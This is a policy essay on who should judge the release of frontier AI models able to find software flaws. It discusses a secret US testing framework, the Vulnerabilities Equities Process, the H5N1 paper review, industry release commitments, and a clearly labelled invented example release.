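The nonprofit Protect Democracy sued on 1 September to obtain the framework, the legal authority behind it and the names of the participating companies (Protect Democracy, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*, 2026). The government soon handed over 132 pages, which revealed very little, according to Marcus's *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026).

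On 30 October the White House's cyber office refused to produce key documents, despite reaching an agreement with the nonprofit in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Reed (2026) reports in *White House withholds AI testing framework records* that the office withheld all 30 records and cited national security. The framework was apparently still unpublished in early December.

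| What outsiders would need to know | Status |
|---|---|
| The test and the threshold | Classified |
| The rules of the framework | Unclassified but withheld |
| Which models it covers | Unpublished |
| Which trusted partners get early access | Unpublished |
| What the government's tests of American models found | Mostly unpublished |

Some of this secrecy makes sense. Hickok (2026) accepts in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that a classified test prevents adversaries from working out which attacks the government can detect. Publishing the tasks would also let developers train their models on them. Neither reason applies to the rules for choosing partners or the definition of a covered model. Hickok also objects that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives the government's auditors no role.

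In June, officials reportedly went further and told CAISI to stop publishing reports on the capabilities of leading models (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The halt can't have been complete, because the results of CAISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI came out in July. But the restriction still makes it harder for software makers and smaller AI companies to find out how quickly models are getting better at hacking.

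Because the threshold is secret, outsiders can't tell whether it is based on a model's marginal risk or only its ability. Suppose the NSA set it at Mythos Preview's level in August 2026 and never changed it. Once open-weight models reached that level, every new closed model as strong as Mythos Preview would still go through a 30-day review, even though attackers could already download something just as good. The review would then delay defenders without holding attackers back. A threshold that rose with the best open-weight model would avoid this.

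### Was this a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues that the Trump administration's steps together amounted to a de facto licensing system, though no single step created one (*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*). He used the same description in October in an article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion in June.

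The description was almost literally true for Anthropic, which needed a licence from 12 June until the controls eased before any foreigner could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. OpenAI only received a request, but it came two weeks after the government had shut down a rival's models. Kessler later told Congress that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they didn't follow the order's procedure. A company would therefore be taking a risk if it treated the next request as optional.

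"Licensing system" is therefore a fair description of June and July. It may also fit the period since August, but that depends on how officials use the framework, which outsiders can't see. Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic's models may have been legitimate. His main concern is that a president could secretly favour an ally or punish a critic. The administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic over military uses of its models, and Transformer found it hard to tell whether the ban was meant to protect safety or hurt the company. The request to OpenAI makes safety a more plausible motive, though officials treated OpenAI, which had cooperated from the start, more gently.

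Others welcomed a government check as overdue. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, wanted Congress to make the review mandatory, according to California Insider. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, praised the plan for a government test to measure when a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, and considered it a stronger basis for review than President Biden's 2023 order. Even Anthropic wrote, on the day it lost both models, that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law.

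The events of the summer give these supporters some encouragement. CAISI tested models and safeguards from two companies within weeks, and both companies sent experts or shared evidence. But the government has not published an estimate of how much either company's model would help attackers or defenders, or of how much the delays harmed defenders. Officials showed that they could examine a model and stop its release quickly, but it is much less clear that they could judge which side the release would help.

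Ferren, a former Defense Department strategist, thinks the restrictions hurt defenders and allies. He wrote on 22 June, while both models were offline, that AI can shift the advantage to defenders if as many of them as possible get it, even if some attackers get it too. He put China's leading models three to eight months behind, so he saw every lost week as a wasted chance to fix software. He cited a report that Mark Carney, Canada's prime minister, warned other leaders that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models.

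The 19 days without Fable 5 were a small part of even a three-month lead, so the direct harm to defenders was probably modest. Ferren's argument for wide access also depends on defenders being able to act on what they find, which many open-source projects couldn't do fast enough in the spring. The damage to trust could last longer. A foreign hospital that builds its defences around an American model now has to plan for losing it overnight, and might sensibly choose a weaker model that it can run on its own computers.

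Heath's criticism, published on 8 June, concerns who controls the process. He describes the order as governing through broad executive discretion, as far as possible beyond the reach of the courts. He expected the government to rely on an alliance with leading AI companies, which would gain from helping to decide who counts as a trusted partner. Four days later, the government coerced one of those companies using export laws that the order does not mention. The legal basis was doubtful, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and was challenged in court on 23 June. The government withdrew the controls a week later.

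The way the framework was made fits his expectation better. Three of the companies it was meant to check commented on the draft, while companies that weren't invited to the White House meeting in August didn't know what the framework contained.

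## Who should make the judgement?

In 2026, AI companies and the US government each decided at times who could use a new model. Neither published an estimate of how those decisions affected defenders. A better judge would need several things that are rarely found together.

The judge would have to know the model, including what it can do with good tools and how easily people get around its safeguards. The judge would also have to know who the attackers are, what they can already do without the model, and how ready defenders are, for instance how many weeks hospitals take to install a patch. The judge should have nothing to gain from either answer, and has to be quick, because a head start shrinks during deliberation. The people who would suffer from a mistake should have some way to replace the judge or overturn the decision.

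The table roughly compares five kinds of judge. A mixed body here means a board whose members come from several institutions or professions.

| | Company | Intelligence agency | Civilian testing institute | Independent evaluator | Mixed body |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the model | Best | If it has access and staff | If it has access and staff | If the company gives access | Depends on its members |
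| Knows the attackers | Sees misuse of its own services | Best, especially on states | Through other agencies | Little | Can get briefings |
| Knows defenders' readiness | Mostly its customers' | Mostly the government's | Some | Little | Well, if defenders sit on it |
| Free of a stake | No | No, if it also hacks | Mostly | Mostly, if it doesn't need developers' money | Only if it has outside members |
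| Speed | Fastest | Unproven | Weeks | Weeks or months | Days to months |
| Answers to the public | Through courts and customers | Through a few legislators | Through ministers | Hardly | Through whoever appoints it |

None of the first four judges knows much about how ready defenders are. For example, operators or their regulators would have to supply the number of unpatched pump controllers in small water systems. Any judge could ask for such figures, so this gap is a reason to collect better evidence but little reason to prefer one judge to another. The judges' differences in accountability and in their stake in the outcome are harder to remove.

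### The argument for government

The argument for moving the decision to government has four premises:

1. Most of the harm from a bad release falls on people outside the company.
2. The company makes money by releasing the model.
3. Only governments see classified information about attackers.
4. Deciding whose safety to trade for whose benefit is a political choice.

The first premise is hard to deny, since a patient whose hospital gets hacked may never have bought anything from an AI company. But moving the decision is only one way to deal with harm to outsiders. *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* (Lyons, 2026), written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, favours relying on lawsuits. If companies have to pay for the injuries their models cause, they have a reason to be careful, and the industry learns from each case which capabilities and designs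 do damage.

Lawsuits work poorly for this kind of harm. A hospital attacked by criminals will seldom find out which model they used, if any. A company also can't pay out more than it has. If a developer worth $50 billion contributed to an attack that cost $200 billion, the victims could recover at most a quarter of their losses, so the developer would have too little reason to prevent the worst cases. But government testing could make lawsuits more effective. In *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues (2024) expect that a company would face enormous claims if public testers had found that its product's catastrophic risks clearly outweighed its usefulness.

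Lyons disputes the second premise by pointing to Mythos Preview, which Anthropic held back without a government order. He thinks companies have commercial and reputational reasons to police themselves when the stakes are high. Anthropic's restraint is evidence for this, but it came from one company on one occasion. Companies also have a strong commercial reason to release quickly. Dean Ball, a former White House staffer who was about to join OpenAI, wrote in his June essay *What Should Be Done* that developers recover a significant part of a model's cost in the few months before rivals catch up. If a model would earn a hypothetical $1 billion a month in that period, giving defenders a 12-week head start would cost its developer nearly $3 billion in sales. Some companies would accept that loss, but it would be unwise to count on all of them doing so every time.

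On the third premise, Zelikow and colleagues are right that companies lack the threat intelligence governments have. But companies see how criminals use their services, which governments mostly don't, and a government can brief people outside its intelligence agencies. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, a commentary on an OpenAI proposal of the same name, warns that the necessary clearances and data-sharing arrangements don't yet exist in usable form, and that creating them may be harder than gathering the intelligence. Even so, an agency's secret information is a reason for it to give evidence to whoever makes the judgement, but not enough reason for it to make the judgement itself.

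The fourth premise matters most. If a release would make a thousand banks safer and two hundred clinics less safe, no test can determine whether that is acceptable. Zelikow and colleagues therefore want evaluators to inform the decision and democratic government to make it. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) accepts much of this and says that democratic governments must ultimately determine the rules, but it would still let the developer make the decision about each release.

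Even if the choice is political, politicians may be too ignorant, slow or self-interested to make it well. Whether that defeats the argument for leaving the choice to government depends on which part of government would decide and who could check it.

### What could go wrong

Governments have few people who understand these models. Ball wrote in June that nobody he knew in the Trump administration had experience of frontier AI. Officials had dismissed a new head of CAISI, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, within days of the appointment. CAISI's other staff had reportedly been under an order to stop work for much of the time since Mythos.

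CAISI tested models and safeguards from both companies that summer, so it evidently had some capacity. But more money may not close the gap. Zelikow and colleagues see no prospect of public institutions matching the companies' capital, staff and knowledge. They propose a lower standard, under which government testers don't have to repeat every expensive test but must be able to check the companies' work rigorously and reach their own conclusions. A few dozen good people could perhaps do that for a handful of developers.

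Lyons's more basic objection is that a drug's chemistry is fixed, whereas a language model can behave unexpectedly across an almost endless range of uses, so a government certificate would give people a false sense of security. This is a good reason not to certify any model as safe. It is a weaker objection to judging who should get the model first, because that only requires comparing the available options. A company making the decision would also face this uncertainty.

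Delay is a more serious problem. It harms defenders, and Ball points out that it also keeps developers from learning. To improve their safeguards without blocking useful work, developers need to see how large numbers of people use the model. Early access for vetted users would provide some of that experience, but those users are unlikely to behave like the general public.

Large companies can also afford review more easily than new ones. Lyons suspects that established companies may welcome licensing for this reason. OpenAI's answer is to review only the most capable models. Khan points out that a start-up would still face the cost once its models reached that level, and that OpenAI's plan doesn't specify the threshold or who pays.

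Officials could also abuse the power. A president could delay a critic's model and approve an ally's without proper scrutiny. Ball also fears that only groups that are already powerful, including the federal government, would get the best AI. Publishing the rules and the reasons for decisions would make favouritism easier to spot. A related danger is that the best-informed companies come to steer the agency. Khan's remedy is the ordinary procedure for binding federal rules, in which the agency announces a change, takes public comments and explains its decision.

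Another difficulty is that an intelligence agency may want software to stay insecure, because it uses flaws to break into the computers of foreign governments and criminals. Suppose it secretly holds 50 flaws, and a new model would help software makers find 30 of them. If those makers got the model early, the agency would lose 30 ways of breaking in. The US government has faced this conflict for years over individual flaws.

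### How the US decides whether to keep a software flaw

When a US agency discovers a zero-day vulnerability, the government can tell the software's maker or keep the flaw secret for its own hacking. It makes this choice through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), which dates from 2010. "Equities" are the interests at stake. *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) revised the VEP's charter to give priority to the public's interest in cybersecurity, unless there is a demonstrable and overriding interest in using the flaw.

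Only government bodies sit on the review board. They include the CIA, the NSA and the military's Cyber Command, which all use flaws to attack, and departments with protective or wider duties, such as Homeland Security, Energy, State and Commerce. Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* describes the procedure:

1. The agency that found the flaw describes it to the board's secretariat and recommends keeping or disclosing it.
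2. The secretariat notifies the other agencies within one business day. They have five days to explain how either choice would affect their work.
3. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes.
4. If the board chooses disclosure, the agency has seven business days to carry it out. If the board keeps the flaw, it reconsiders every year, or within one business day of learning that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting it.

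The board can also choose a middle option, such as telling only selected organisations or limiting how the government uses the flaw. On paper, agencies with conflicting interests can reach a decision within a few weeks.

The process worked worse in practice, at least at first. Michael Daniel, who advised President Obama on cybersecurity, told Zero Day that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013, and it did so internally. The public didn't learn of the process until 2014. Some flaws still never reach the board, including those an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or gets from a foreign government under certain agreements.

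Rob Joyce, then the White House's cybersecurity coordinator, defended the process in 2017 in *Improving and Making the Vulnerability Equities Process Transparent*. He listed four groups of interests that the board weighs: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commerce, and relations with other countries. He compared disclosing every flaw to "unilateral disarmament", because adversaries would keep theirs. He also doubted that American disclosures would often fix the flaws that adversaries were using.

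Officials have said that the government discloses more than 90 per cent of the flaws the board reviews. The first public count, in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's one-page *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, was 39 flaws disclosed in the 2023 fiscal year. Twenty-nine were new to the board, and it had decided in earlier years to keep the other ten secret.

The appendix does not give the number of flaws the board kept. If 39 was 90 per cent of the total, the board kept about four. If the rate had fallen to 50 per cent, it kept 39. Outsiders can't tell which figure is closer, and neither would include the flaws that never reached the board.

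The intelligence agencies also don't collect data on how many disclosed flaws were patched, even though they are supposed to weigh how much disclosure benefits defenders. Katie Moussouris, a former Microsoft security strategist, told Zero Day that there is no reliable formula for the risk a flaw poses, and that even software makers often don't know which medical devices or banking machines contain their code.

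The record is too limited to show that government agencies can be trusted to weigh attack against defence when some of them also carry out attacks, though it doesn't prove that the board usually chooses badly. The 39 disclosures were useful if makers acted on them, and the ten reversals suggest that the yearly reviews have some effect. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the figures, said the public doesn't know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones. Wyden's office thinks even the classified reports to Congress contain too little for proper oversight.

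AI makes the old process harder to defend. In September, *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argued that the large number of flaws AI will soon discover demands changes. A board that disclosed 39 flaws in a year can't debate thousands individually. Joyce's argument about adversaries also gets weaker. If similar models lead different people to the same flaws, as seems to have happened with PHP, an adversary is more likely to know about a flaw the government keeps secret.

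A judge of AI models would face the NSA's conflict of interest on a larger scale, since releasing one model can expose many of the flaws the judge exploits to collect intelligence. There is no public evidence that the NSA has delayed a model to protect its intelligence collection, and it also has a duty to defend government networks. But with a classified threshold and unpublished decisions, outsiders would be unlikely to notice if it delayed one for that reason.

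### The bird flu papers

The other precedent comes from virology. In 2011 Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin each led a team that altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, a common stand-in for humans in flu research. Their findings could help health officials recognise dangerous strains in nature, but could also help someone create such a strain.

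The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both H5N1 studies, according to CIDRAP News' *NSABB reverses recommendation on H5N1 studies* (2012). The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether the journals *Science* and *Nature* should publish them. Science's *Surprising Twist in Debate Over Lab-Made H5N1* (2012) describes the board's members as scientists from several disciplines, veterinarians and biosecurity experts. *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins* (Collins, 2012) makes clear that the board could only advise.

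In December 2011 the board recommended leaving out key details. Selected scientists would get the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. In February a panel convened by the World Health Organization instead supported full publication, MDedge reported.

The NSABB met again in private on 29 and 30 March 2012. Its members read revised versions of both papers, questioned the researchers and received a classified security briefing. They voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full, and 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's after some scientific clarifications. Collins, the director of NIH, accepted the advice in April (Medical Xpress, 2012).

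In its *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the NSABB published its reasons, including those of the six members who lost the vote. The majority concluded that the revised papers would not soon enable anyone to endanger public health, because the altered viruses did not appear to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The minority thought Fouchier's paper could enable this.

They also disagreed about how much the data would help defenders. The majority expected it to improve monitoring of flu in animals and people, and to help with decisions about vaccines. The minority replied that existing monitoring could not detect a highly transmissible flu virus before it spread, so most of the benefits were unlikely to arrive soon. The NSABB offered no figures on how quickly health agencies could use the data, so members had to rely on their own impressions. An AI company faces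 the same question about defenders when it assumes that software makers will fix the flaws its model finds.

The board reversed its decision after the papers had changed and it had received new information, some of it secret. The reversal is better evidence that a panel of experts can change its mind than that its first answer was wrong. The board could do so only because it had started with the cautious answer, since nobody could have taken the details back after publication.

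The process had other weaknesses. It took about four months from the first recommendation to the final decision, which is as long as AISI's lowest estimate of how far open-weight models lag in hacking ability. NIH had a stake because it had funded the research, although outside experts advised it. The review also began when the papers were ready to publish, even though the board itself wrote that such concerns should come up early in the research. For AI, that would mean starting the review before the developer has paid for training and announced a launch date.

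The board also had no way to share sensitive findings only with people who needed them for public health or security. It saw a critical need for one, but creating it raised complicated legal questions. AI developers can already limit access to models on their own servers to trusted users, so a similar board could let defenders use a model while it gathered evidence about a wider release. With open weights, the board would have no way to limit access, as with the flu papers.

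### Dividing the job

Several proposals give testing and deciding to different people.

| Proposed by | Who tests | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI, for the most capable models | The developer |
| Anthropic, as Khan describes its plan | A testing regime modelled on aviation safety | The developer, but government can block or reverse a release that fails |
| Zelikow and colleagues | Civilian government institutes, working with companies and intelligence agencies | Elected governments and their regulators |
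| Ball | Private auditors licensed by government | The developer, which risks losing its certificate |

Under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would recommend safeguards but could not stop a release. The developer would have to publish the findings and its response, which might embarrass a company that ignored a serious warning. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty. Khan concludes that the requirement would have force only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. A government that disliked the reviews could make them meaningless by cutting CAISI's budget.

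A better rule for a missed deadline would be to release the model to vetted defenders but not yet to the public. A slow review would then no longer keep the model from defenders or give attackers access to it. The developer would still lose sales, so the review would need a final date.

Ball prefers private auditors because they can pay more than the government and hire faster. He also thinks foreign governments would trust them more than an American agency. They would examine the whole company, including models it uses only internally, instead of approving each release. A company that lost its certificate could also lose its insurance and its large customers. Ball accepts that the auditors would at first mostly check whether companies follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks set thresholds for what attackers could do but not for what defenders would gain, so the audits would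 leave out the defensive side of the balance. Khan also doubts the need for a new auditing industry when there are only about five frontier developers, and suggests that government testers might be faster and more independent.

Zelikow and colleagues separate the roles most clearly. Their testers would share findings with regulators but would not regulate, partly so that companies would be willing to show them sensitive work. Civilian institutes would lead, and intelligence and defence agencies would contribute what they know. The June 2026 executive order did nearly the opposite by giving the NSA's director the final say on which models it covers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights complained that the order created a framework for regulation but left it voluntary.

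The two precedents support the civilian arrangement. The intelligence agencies should brief the civilian authority and test models for it, but they shouldn't have a vote on whether software makers get a tool that would fix the flaws the agencies exploit. Hospital and utility regulators should supply data on how long their sectors take to patch, which neither the companies nor the agencies have. The authority should publish its decision with the reasons and any dissent, as the NSABB did, even if it has to remove some details. It should also check afterwards how many flaws defenders fixed, which the VEP has never done for its disclosures.

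Somebody also has to oversee the authority. Legislators can do that only if they know how many models it delayed, for how long and on whose advice, and Wyden's experience suggests that they won't get this information unless the law requires it. Judges are better placed to decide whether the authority followed its rules than whether it measured a model's hacking ability correctly. Courts also tend to be slow, and if one takes six months to overturn a bad refusal, the open-weight models may already have caught up. Appeals would therefore need a deadline of weeks, and the judges would need access to the classified evidence.

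## What would a release commitment to a government contain?

A law could give a civilian authority power over releases, or developers could agree to do so themselves. A release commitment is a developer's promise, made publicly or to a government, about the conditions under which it will release a model. Developers have made many such promises since 2023, but hardly any of these promises let someone outside the company decide about a release.

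Take a developer that wants to release a model on 1 June. It could have promised the government any of four things:

- To inform: in April the developer tells officials what the model can do. They can warn hospitals, but the release goes ahead on 1 June whatever they think of it.
- To allow tests: officials also get the model and can check the developer's account of it. The developer is free to ignore what they find.
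- To wait: the developer holds the model back until officials have had it for, say, 60 days. They can delay the release but can't prevent it.
- To abide by the finding: if officials conclude that only software makers should have the model for now, only software makers get it.

Only a promise to abide by the government's decision gives officials the final say, but it works badly without the other promises. If officials can't run tests, they have to trust the developer's figures. A promise to wait does little good if officials have no model to examine in the meantime.

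A company can also promise to follow one of its own rules, such as a threshold in its safety framework. This promise limits what the company may do, but its own staff still judge whether a model has crossed the threshold.

### What companies have promised so far

In July 2023 seven American companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to test new models before release, partly with outside experts, for dangers that included help with biological weapons and hacking. They also promised to share information about dangerous capabilities with governments and with one another, protect unreleased weights from theft, and publish what each new model could and couldn't do. The commitments didn't give the government a right to run its own tests or any say over release.

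Most large developers now test for dangerous capabilities and publish some of the results, so the promises may have helped establish a habit. But it is hard to catch a company breaking them, because they didn't specify which tests to run, how independent the outsiders had to be or what result should stop a release.

At the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, several governments and leading AI companies agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The agreement was a statement of intent, with no timetable and no list of models. About a year later, the British and American AI safety institutes published the results of their first joint pre-release tests, on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and on OpenAI's o1.

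The commitments companies made in Seoul in May 2024 went furthest on paper. Sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each would set thresholds at which a risk became intolerable and, in the extreme, would not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below them. Companies could set the thresholds themselves, with advice from their home governments "as appropriate".

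The result was mixed, since not every company framework that METR compared in 2025 had set thresholds. One of the sixteen companies in Seoul was China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai, which developed GLM-5.3. So a voluntary promise can include a developer that American and British officials have no power over, even if it barely changes how that developer releases its weights.

The agreements with the US standards institute are more practical. The body now called CAISI announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. MeriTalk reports that it has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. CAISI can test the companies' models before and after release, and developers often supply versions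 with weakened safeguards or none. Experts from other agencies can take part, and some testing can take place in classified settings.

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST describes the benefits as shared information, a clearer picture of AI capabilities and "voluntary product improvements". But its announcement mentions no waiting period and no duty to follow CAISI's findings.

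The agreements also didn't protect the companies from sudden decisions. Anthropic had an agreement in June 2026, when the Commerce Department, which includes CAISI, forced Anthropic's models off the market. A company that lets the government test its models would reasonably want to know in advance what the government may do with the results.

The newest set of promises is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by the company's board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project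 optimism and police yourselves." That seems fair as far as release is concerned, because an outside auditor can check whether a company follows its rules, but the company still decides who gets the model.

| | Inform | Allow government tests | Wait | Abide by the government's finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | Yes, in general terms | No | No | No |
| Bletchley, 2023 | No firm duty | In principle | No | No |
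| Seoul, 2024 | In general terms | Where companies think it appropriate | Only if a model crosses the company's own threshold | No |
| CAISI agreements, 2024–26 | Yes | Yes | None announced | None announced |
| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Up to 30 days, voluntarily | No |
| White House Accord, 2026 | None reported | None reported | None reported | None reported |

### If-then commitments

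The Seoul promises follow the if-then pattern that Holden Karnofsky helped to develop in 2023 and explained in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank. An if-then commitment has the form "if a model has capability X, then safeguards Y must be in place", and the developer delays the model if the safeguards aren't ready.

His main example concerns weapons of mass destruction. The "if", or tripwire, is that the model can advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic chemical or biological weapon. The "then" is that the developer may release the model only in ways that reliably keep a determined person from getting such advice, and must store the weights so securely that terrorists are very unlikely to obtain them. A developer that can't do both shouldn't release or keep the model.

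People who disagree about the future can still agree on the rule, which is part of its appeal. Those who expect dangerous models next year think it will soon protect people, and those who expect them in thirty years think it will require little more than some testing. Karnofsky also wanted companies to try such rules voluntarily, so that regulators could later adopt the ones that worked.

It is hard to tell whether a model has reached the tripwire. Nobody can safely ask novices to make the weapon with and without the model, and trials with harmless substitutes are slow, so developers mostly give the model a much easier task, such as a written biology test. A model that fails is unlikely to give good advice on weapons, but one that passes may still be far from the tripwire, so a cautious developer has to act early and accept some false alarms.

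Karnofsky describes another method that needs no AI. A human expert plays the part of a future model and answers one group of volunteers' questions by chat, while a second group works without the expert. This shows which steps are hardest and where advice helps most. The method would work for defenders too. If ten small hospitals could chat with an excellent security expert for two months and still installed patches no faster, that would be a strong sign that access to a new model wouldn't help them much either.

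If-then commitments suit the risk of biological weapons better than the risk of software attacks. For biological weapons, the developer can usually supply the safeguard itself by making the model refuse. Much of the protection against software attacks comes from patches that other people have to install. A developer can't promise that hospitals will install them, but it can promise to hold the model back until most hospitals have done so or a fixed date passes, whichever comes first.

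The "if" would also have to change. Karnofsky's tripwire, like the thresholds in companies' frameworks, depends on what an attacker could do with the model. A better rule for the offence-defence balance would be "If attackers succeed more often when both sides have this model than when neither does, then defenders get it first." This rule would require testers to measure defence too, and it would set the order of release instead of banning release.

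An if-then commitment with a precise "if" can also fail because its "then" is vague. Karnofsky noted that Google DeepMind's 2024 framework listed dangerous capabilities and possible safeguards, but left the company to decide case by case which safeguards to apply to which capabilities. A government that accepted such a commitment would know when to expect safeguards, but not which ones.

### Warning the defenders

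*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee and colleagues, 2024) focuses on reporting dangerous capabilities to the people who can prepare for them. It adapts the procedure that researchers use to report software flaws privately.

A "finder", who may be a developer, a government tester or an independent researcher, reports the capability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator passes the important reports to "defenders", mostly agencies responsible for particular dangers. The defenders then have as long as possible to respond before the public learns of the capability. An agency might strengthen the systems at risk, and the developer might add safeguards.

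O'Brien and colleagues proposed this to fill several gaps in American policy at the time. There was no agreement on which capabilities were dangerous or how to test for them. People who discovered dangerous capabilities had reasons not to report them, existing reports were hard for the government to use, and for some dangers no agency was clearly in charge. They wanted Congress to appoint the coordinator and strengthen the duty to report, and the president or Congress to name a lead agency for each danger. Developers would write plans for responding to discoveries of dangerous capabilities and accept reports from outside researchers.

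Many of the experts interviewed thought current definitions of a dangerous capability were too vague. Under a vague definition, a company that fears punishment for not reporting may report everything and overwhelm the coordinator, while one that doubts the law will protect it may report nothing.

The commitment is mainly a promise to inform, and a warning about a model is less useful than a warning about a flaw. A software maker can fix its program if it is told that line 212 is faulty. If it hears only that a new model is very good at finding faults in programs like its own, it knows to hurry but not where to look. It needs the model, or a list of what the model found. In one scenario that O'Brien and colleagues work through, the government and developers go beyond a warning. They find a hacking capability before release and use it together to protect critical infrastructure. O'Brien and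 colleagues also recommend that developers look for capabilities that would help defenders and share them through the same channel.

A coordinator could therefore do more good by arranging access than by forwarding reports. It could also help with a problem that Anthropic had in April 2026, when few of its first partners came from power, water or healthcare. A developer may not know which company makes the pump controllers in most small waterworks, but a government agency should be able to find out.

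### The terms to settle

A commitment that affected the release decision would first have to define which models it covers. The simplest measure is how much computation a developer uses to train a model. President Biden's 2023 order required reports on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold would now miss most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some of the most advanced, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on an article by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer.

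Comparing new models with a fixed list of old ones has the opposite fault, because it eventually covers too many models. The 2023 White House commitments applied to models more powerful than any then on the market, including GPT-4. Many models now meet that description, including some that anyone can download. A better commitment would cover any model that beats the best open-weight model by a set margin on tests of hacking or biology. The same margin should apply when a model gets a major update or a new set of tools, since either can make an old model much more dangerous.

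The commitment should require the developer to supply evidence on how much its model helps with attack and with defence, and the government to supply evidence on who the attackers are and how fast hospitals and others install patches. If the government doesn't do so, it shouldn't be able to fault the developer for the missing evidence.

The CAISI agreements are a reasonable starting point for deciding who tests, because CAISI has the experience and can work with classified information. But testing just before each release comes late, when the developer has already spent its money and told its customers about the model. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, wants the law to require "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Anthropic has already begun to work with some. Embedded evaluators would hear about a surprising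 result months earlier than CAISI would. They might also come to share the company's views, so it would be sensible for someone else to write the final assessment.

The commitment should set separate time limits for testing and for the head start defenders get before public release. Testing should take weeks, but the head start may need to last months, depending on how fast defenders can patch and how far behind attackers' models are. If a single waiting period covers both, officials may use up the defenders' time on testing. If the testers miss their deadline, vetted defenders should get the model anyway, and the public should get it by a final date.

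The authority should also be able to choose between trusted access, public access through the developer's servers with particular safeguards, and publication of the weights, rather than only approving or refusing a release. Withholding a model from everyone should require a stronger justification, because it takes the model away from defenders too. Publishing the weights should require a separate decision, even after months of safe use on the developer's servers, because nobody can reverse it.

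Restrictions tend to outlive their purpose unless the commitment says when they end. Three events could end them: defenders have fixed most of the vulnerabilities the model can find, attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, or a fixed date arrives. The fixed date matters most to the developer, because without one, defenders who are slow to patch could block a release for years. Some of them might even prefer the delay, since it gives them a powerful tool that their competitors lack.

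Finally, developers would want something in return for giving up the release decision, which is worth a lot of money. The government could promise deadlines, written reasons, protection for trade secrets and a quick appeal. It should also promise to tell software makers about every flaw its testers find in their products using the model. Otherwise the testing could supply intelligence agencies with new ways to break into computers, and developers would have good reason to withhold their models from testing.

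After the summer of 2026, a developer might well accept such a deal. Under an agreement with deadlines and an appeal, Anthropic might have had to wait longer for the first release of its models but could have planned for the delay.

### An invented release, step by step

The following example is invented, including every date and figure. By 2027, a developer called Alder has trained a model called Heron. Alder has promised a civilian authority that it will inform the authority, allow tests, wait for the finding, and abide by it.

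| Date | What happens | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Alder gives notice that it wants to release Heron to the public on 1 May. Heron can exploit 62 of 100 recent flaws, and the best open-weight model 40. | The agreement covers any model with a lead of ten or more, so it covers Heron. |
| 8 March | The authority's testers get Heron, with and without safeguards. | Six makers of hospital software get it on the same day. |
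| 7 April | The testers report what happened on copies of hospital networks. | Another 60 software makers and hospital service firms get Heron. The public waits until 30 June at the latest. |
| 19 May | The makers have fixed 180 of the 300 serious flaws they found with Heron. The average fix has reached half of hospital computers. | The restriction stays. The authority pays for technicians to help hospitals install updates. |
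| 10 June | A foreign developer publishes an open-weight model that exploits 55 of the 100 flaws. | Heron's lead is down to seven, so the authority has a week to lift the restriction or explain why not. |
| 17 June | The makers have fixed 255 flaws, and the average fix has reached 70 per cent of computers. | Alder may release Heron to the public through its own servers. Only vetted users can get it to write exploits. |
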